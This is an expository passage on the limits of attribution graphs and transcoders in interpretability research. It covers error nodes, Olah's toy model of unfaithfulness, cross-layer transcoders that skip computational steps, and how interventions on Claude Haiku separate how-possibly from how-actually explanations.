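Error nodes stand for output that the original model's MLP blocks do produce, but the graph does not show what causes that output or what it represents. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also does not show why attention heads attend where they do. In the Dallas graph, for example, heads carry information about Texas to the end of the prompt, but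 the graph does not show why they attend to the right place.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when a feature's inactivity explains the output. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

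### Same outputs, different steps

A transcoder can predict an MLP block's outputs perfectly on ordinary text and still compute them differently from the block. An attribution graph built with such a transcoder would be a how-possibly explanation, in Craver's sense, of the original model's output.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that this can happen even in a very simple case. He trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, appeared often enough in the training data, the transcoder memorized it by learning a feature that responded to that particular list and produced the whole answer. It did so because the training penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

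The difference appears when the input changes slightly. In a simplified version, the memorizing feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result, if positive, to each of the first three outputs. For 1, 1, 1 it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.5, the original model gives 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Olah found that the feature disappeared when training also rewarded the transcoder for responding to small changes as the original did. He doesn't think the match should be perfect in large models, because superposition may add small responses unrelated to the mechanism.

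Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a network by leaving out intermediate steps of its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built network. The network takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer detects the two differences, and its second layer checks that both are present. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it never used a feature in the second layer. Instead, features in the first layer recognized the right combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, as a look-up table would, without the network's second step.

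The penalty for active features encourages a replacement model to use one feature that writes to several layers instead of a separate feature for each layer. The penalty increases with the length of the vectors that a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41. If two features each write one such vector, their lengths add up to 2, so the penalty is larger.

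Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models, but it is a reason to distrust the short paths that make cross-layer graphs attractive.

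Studies of addition give another reason for caution. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as small networks do modular addition. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain look-up features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These could be two descriptions of one process, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure while preserving the information in it. They also note that a graph traces one calculation, such as 57 + 39, and doesn't directly show how the model adds in general.

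### Functional form and human abstractions

Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed parameter decomposition partly as an alternative to transcoders, object that transcoders have a different functional form from the original network. This makes it hard to relate a transcoder's features to the original network's parameters and nonlinear functions. They argue that researchers therefore can't easily use an explanation based on transcoders to edit the weights or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar kinds of text.

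An explanation can differ in form from the network it describes and still be correct, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis can. The objection to a difference in form is stronger against cross-layer transcoders than against single-layer ones. A single-layer transcoder is a kind of MLP block, with more neurons and fewer of them active. But no neuron in a transformer writes directly to ten layers at once, so a cross-layer feature can't correspond to one neuron, and researchers have to show that it corresponds to something else.

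In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object to substitutes of every kind, including features, circuits and graphs. They argue that researchers have to impose abstractions to make a model understandable, and that people may then mistake these abstractions for the model's own concepts. They accept that substitutes can be useful for analysis and debugging, but they are mainly concerned with explanations for people who use a model in their work and need to know what would change its answer.

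This criticism applies well to the supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. A group of features for saying "during" would therefore be the researchers' construction. They also mislabelled several addition features when they relied only on text examples.

A category that people devised can still pick out a real difference in the model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so the "Texas" group could have failed to behave like a representation of Texas. Its success shows that those features together affect the answer in the way the label suggests, but not that Haiku has a single part for Texas.

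### What interventions on the original establish

The best reply to the how-possibly objection is that researchers can check the graph against the original model instead of trusting it. Lindsey and colleagues use the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening in Haiku. When an intervention has the predicted effect, the relevant part of the graph becomes a how-actually explanation. The Dallas experiments provide this evidence for some parts of the graph but not for others.

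| Claim about Haiku on this prompt | Evidence from interventions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern for Texas affects which capital it names | Swapping in California gives "Sacramento" | How-actually |
| A separate pattern affects whether it names a capital | Inhibiting that pattern gives answers that aren't capitals | How-actually |
| The pattern for Dallas produces the pattern for Texas | Inhibiting the first weakens the second | Partly supported |
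| The MLP blocks take the same steps as the transcoder | None | How-possibly |
| Heads attend to the right words for a particular reason | None | Not in the graph |

The claim about Texas has the strongest support because it meets both parts of Craver's test. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt changes the pattern, and changing the pattern changes the answer.

The step from Dallas to Texas is less secure because of how the experiments work. To inhibit a feature that writes to several layers, the experimenter calculates the altered MLP outputs in advance and holds them fixed up to a chosen layer. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed. Any direct effect on a feature within those layers must then match the graph, even if the original model would have behaved differently. Only the later effects really test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in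 the model's answer as the most important of these. A sharper experiment would inhibit the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal strength. If Haiku still answered "Austin", that would be good evidence that Dallas affects the answer mainly through Texas.

Even the well-supported claims are more about the direction of an effect than its size. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers used negative values. They also sometimes activated new features far more strongly than usual. Such interventions don't meet the requirement that the activity in an experiment resemble what occurs naturally. Some predictions were also wrong in detail. On "36+59=", suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number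 ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

A successful intervention can also fail to distinguish a correct graph from an incorrect one. In the hand-built network with four inputs, suppose a researcher inhibits one of the transcoder's look-up features. The network's answer changes, as the transcoder's graph predicts, even though the network reaches that answer in two steps and the graph has only one. To expose the mistake, the researcher would have to erase the first layer's record that a differs from b while leaving the inputs alone. The original network's answer would then change, but the transcoder's would not.

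A researcher who has only the graph would have no reason to try this, because the missing step isn't in it. Comparing graphs from different kinds of transcoder is one way to find such steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that transcoders trained for each layer of Gemma-2-2B revealed features that a cross-layer transcoder lacked. These features were involved in reciting a software licence, and manipulating them affected the output.
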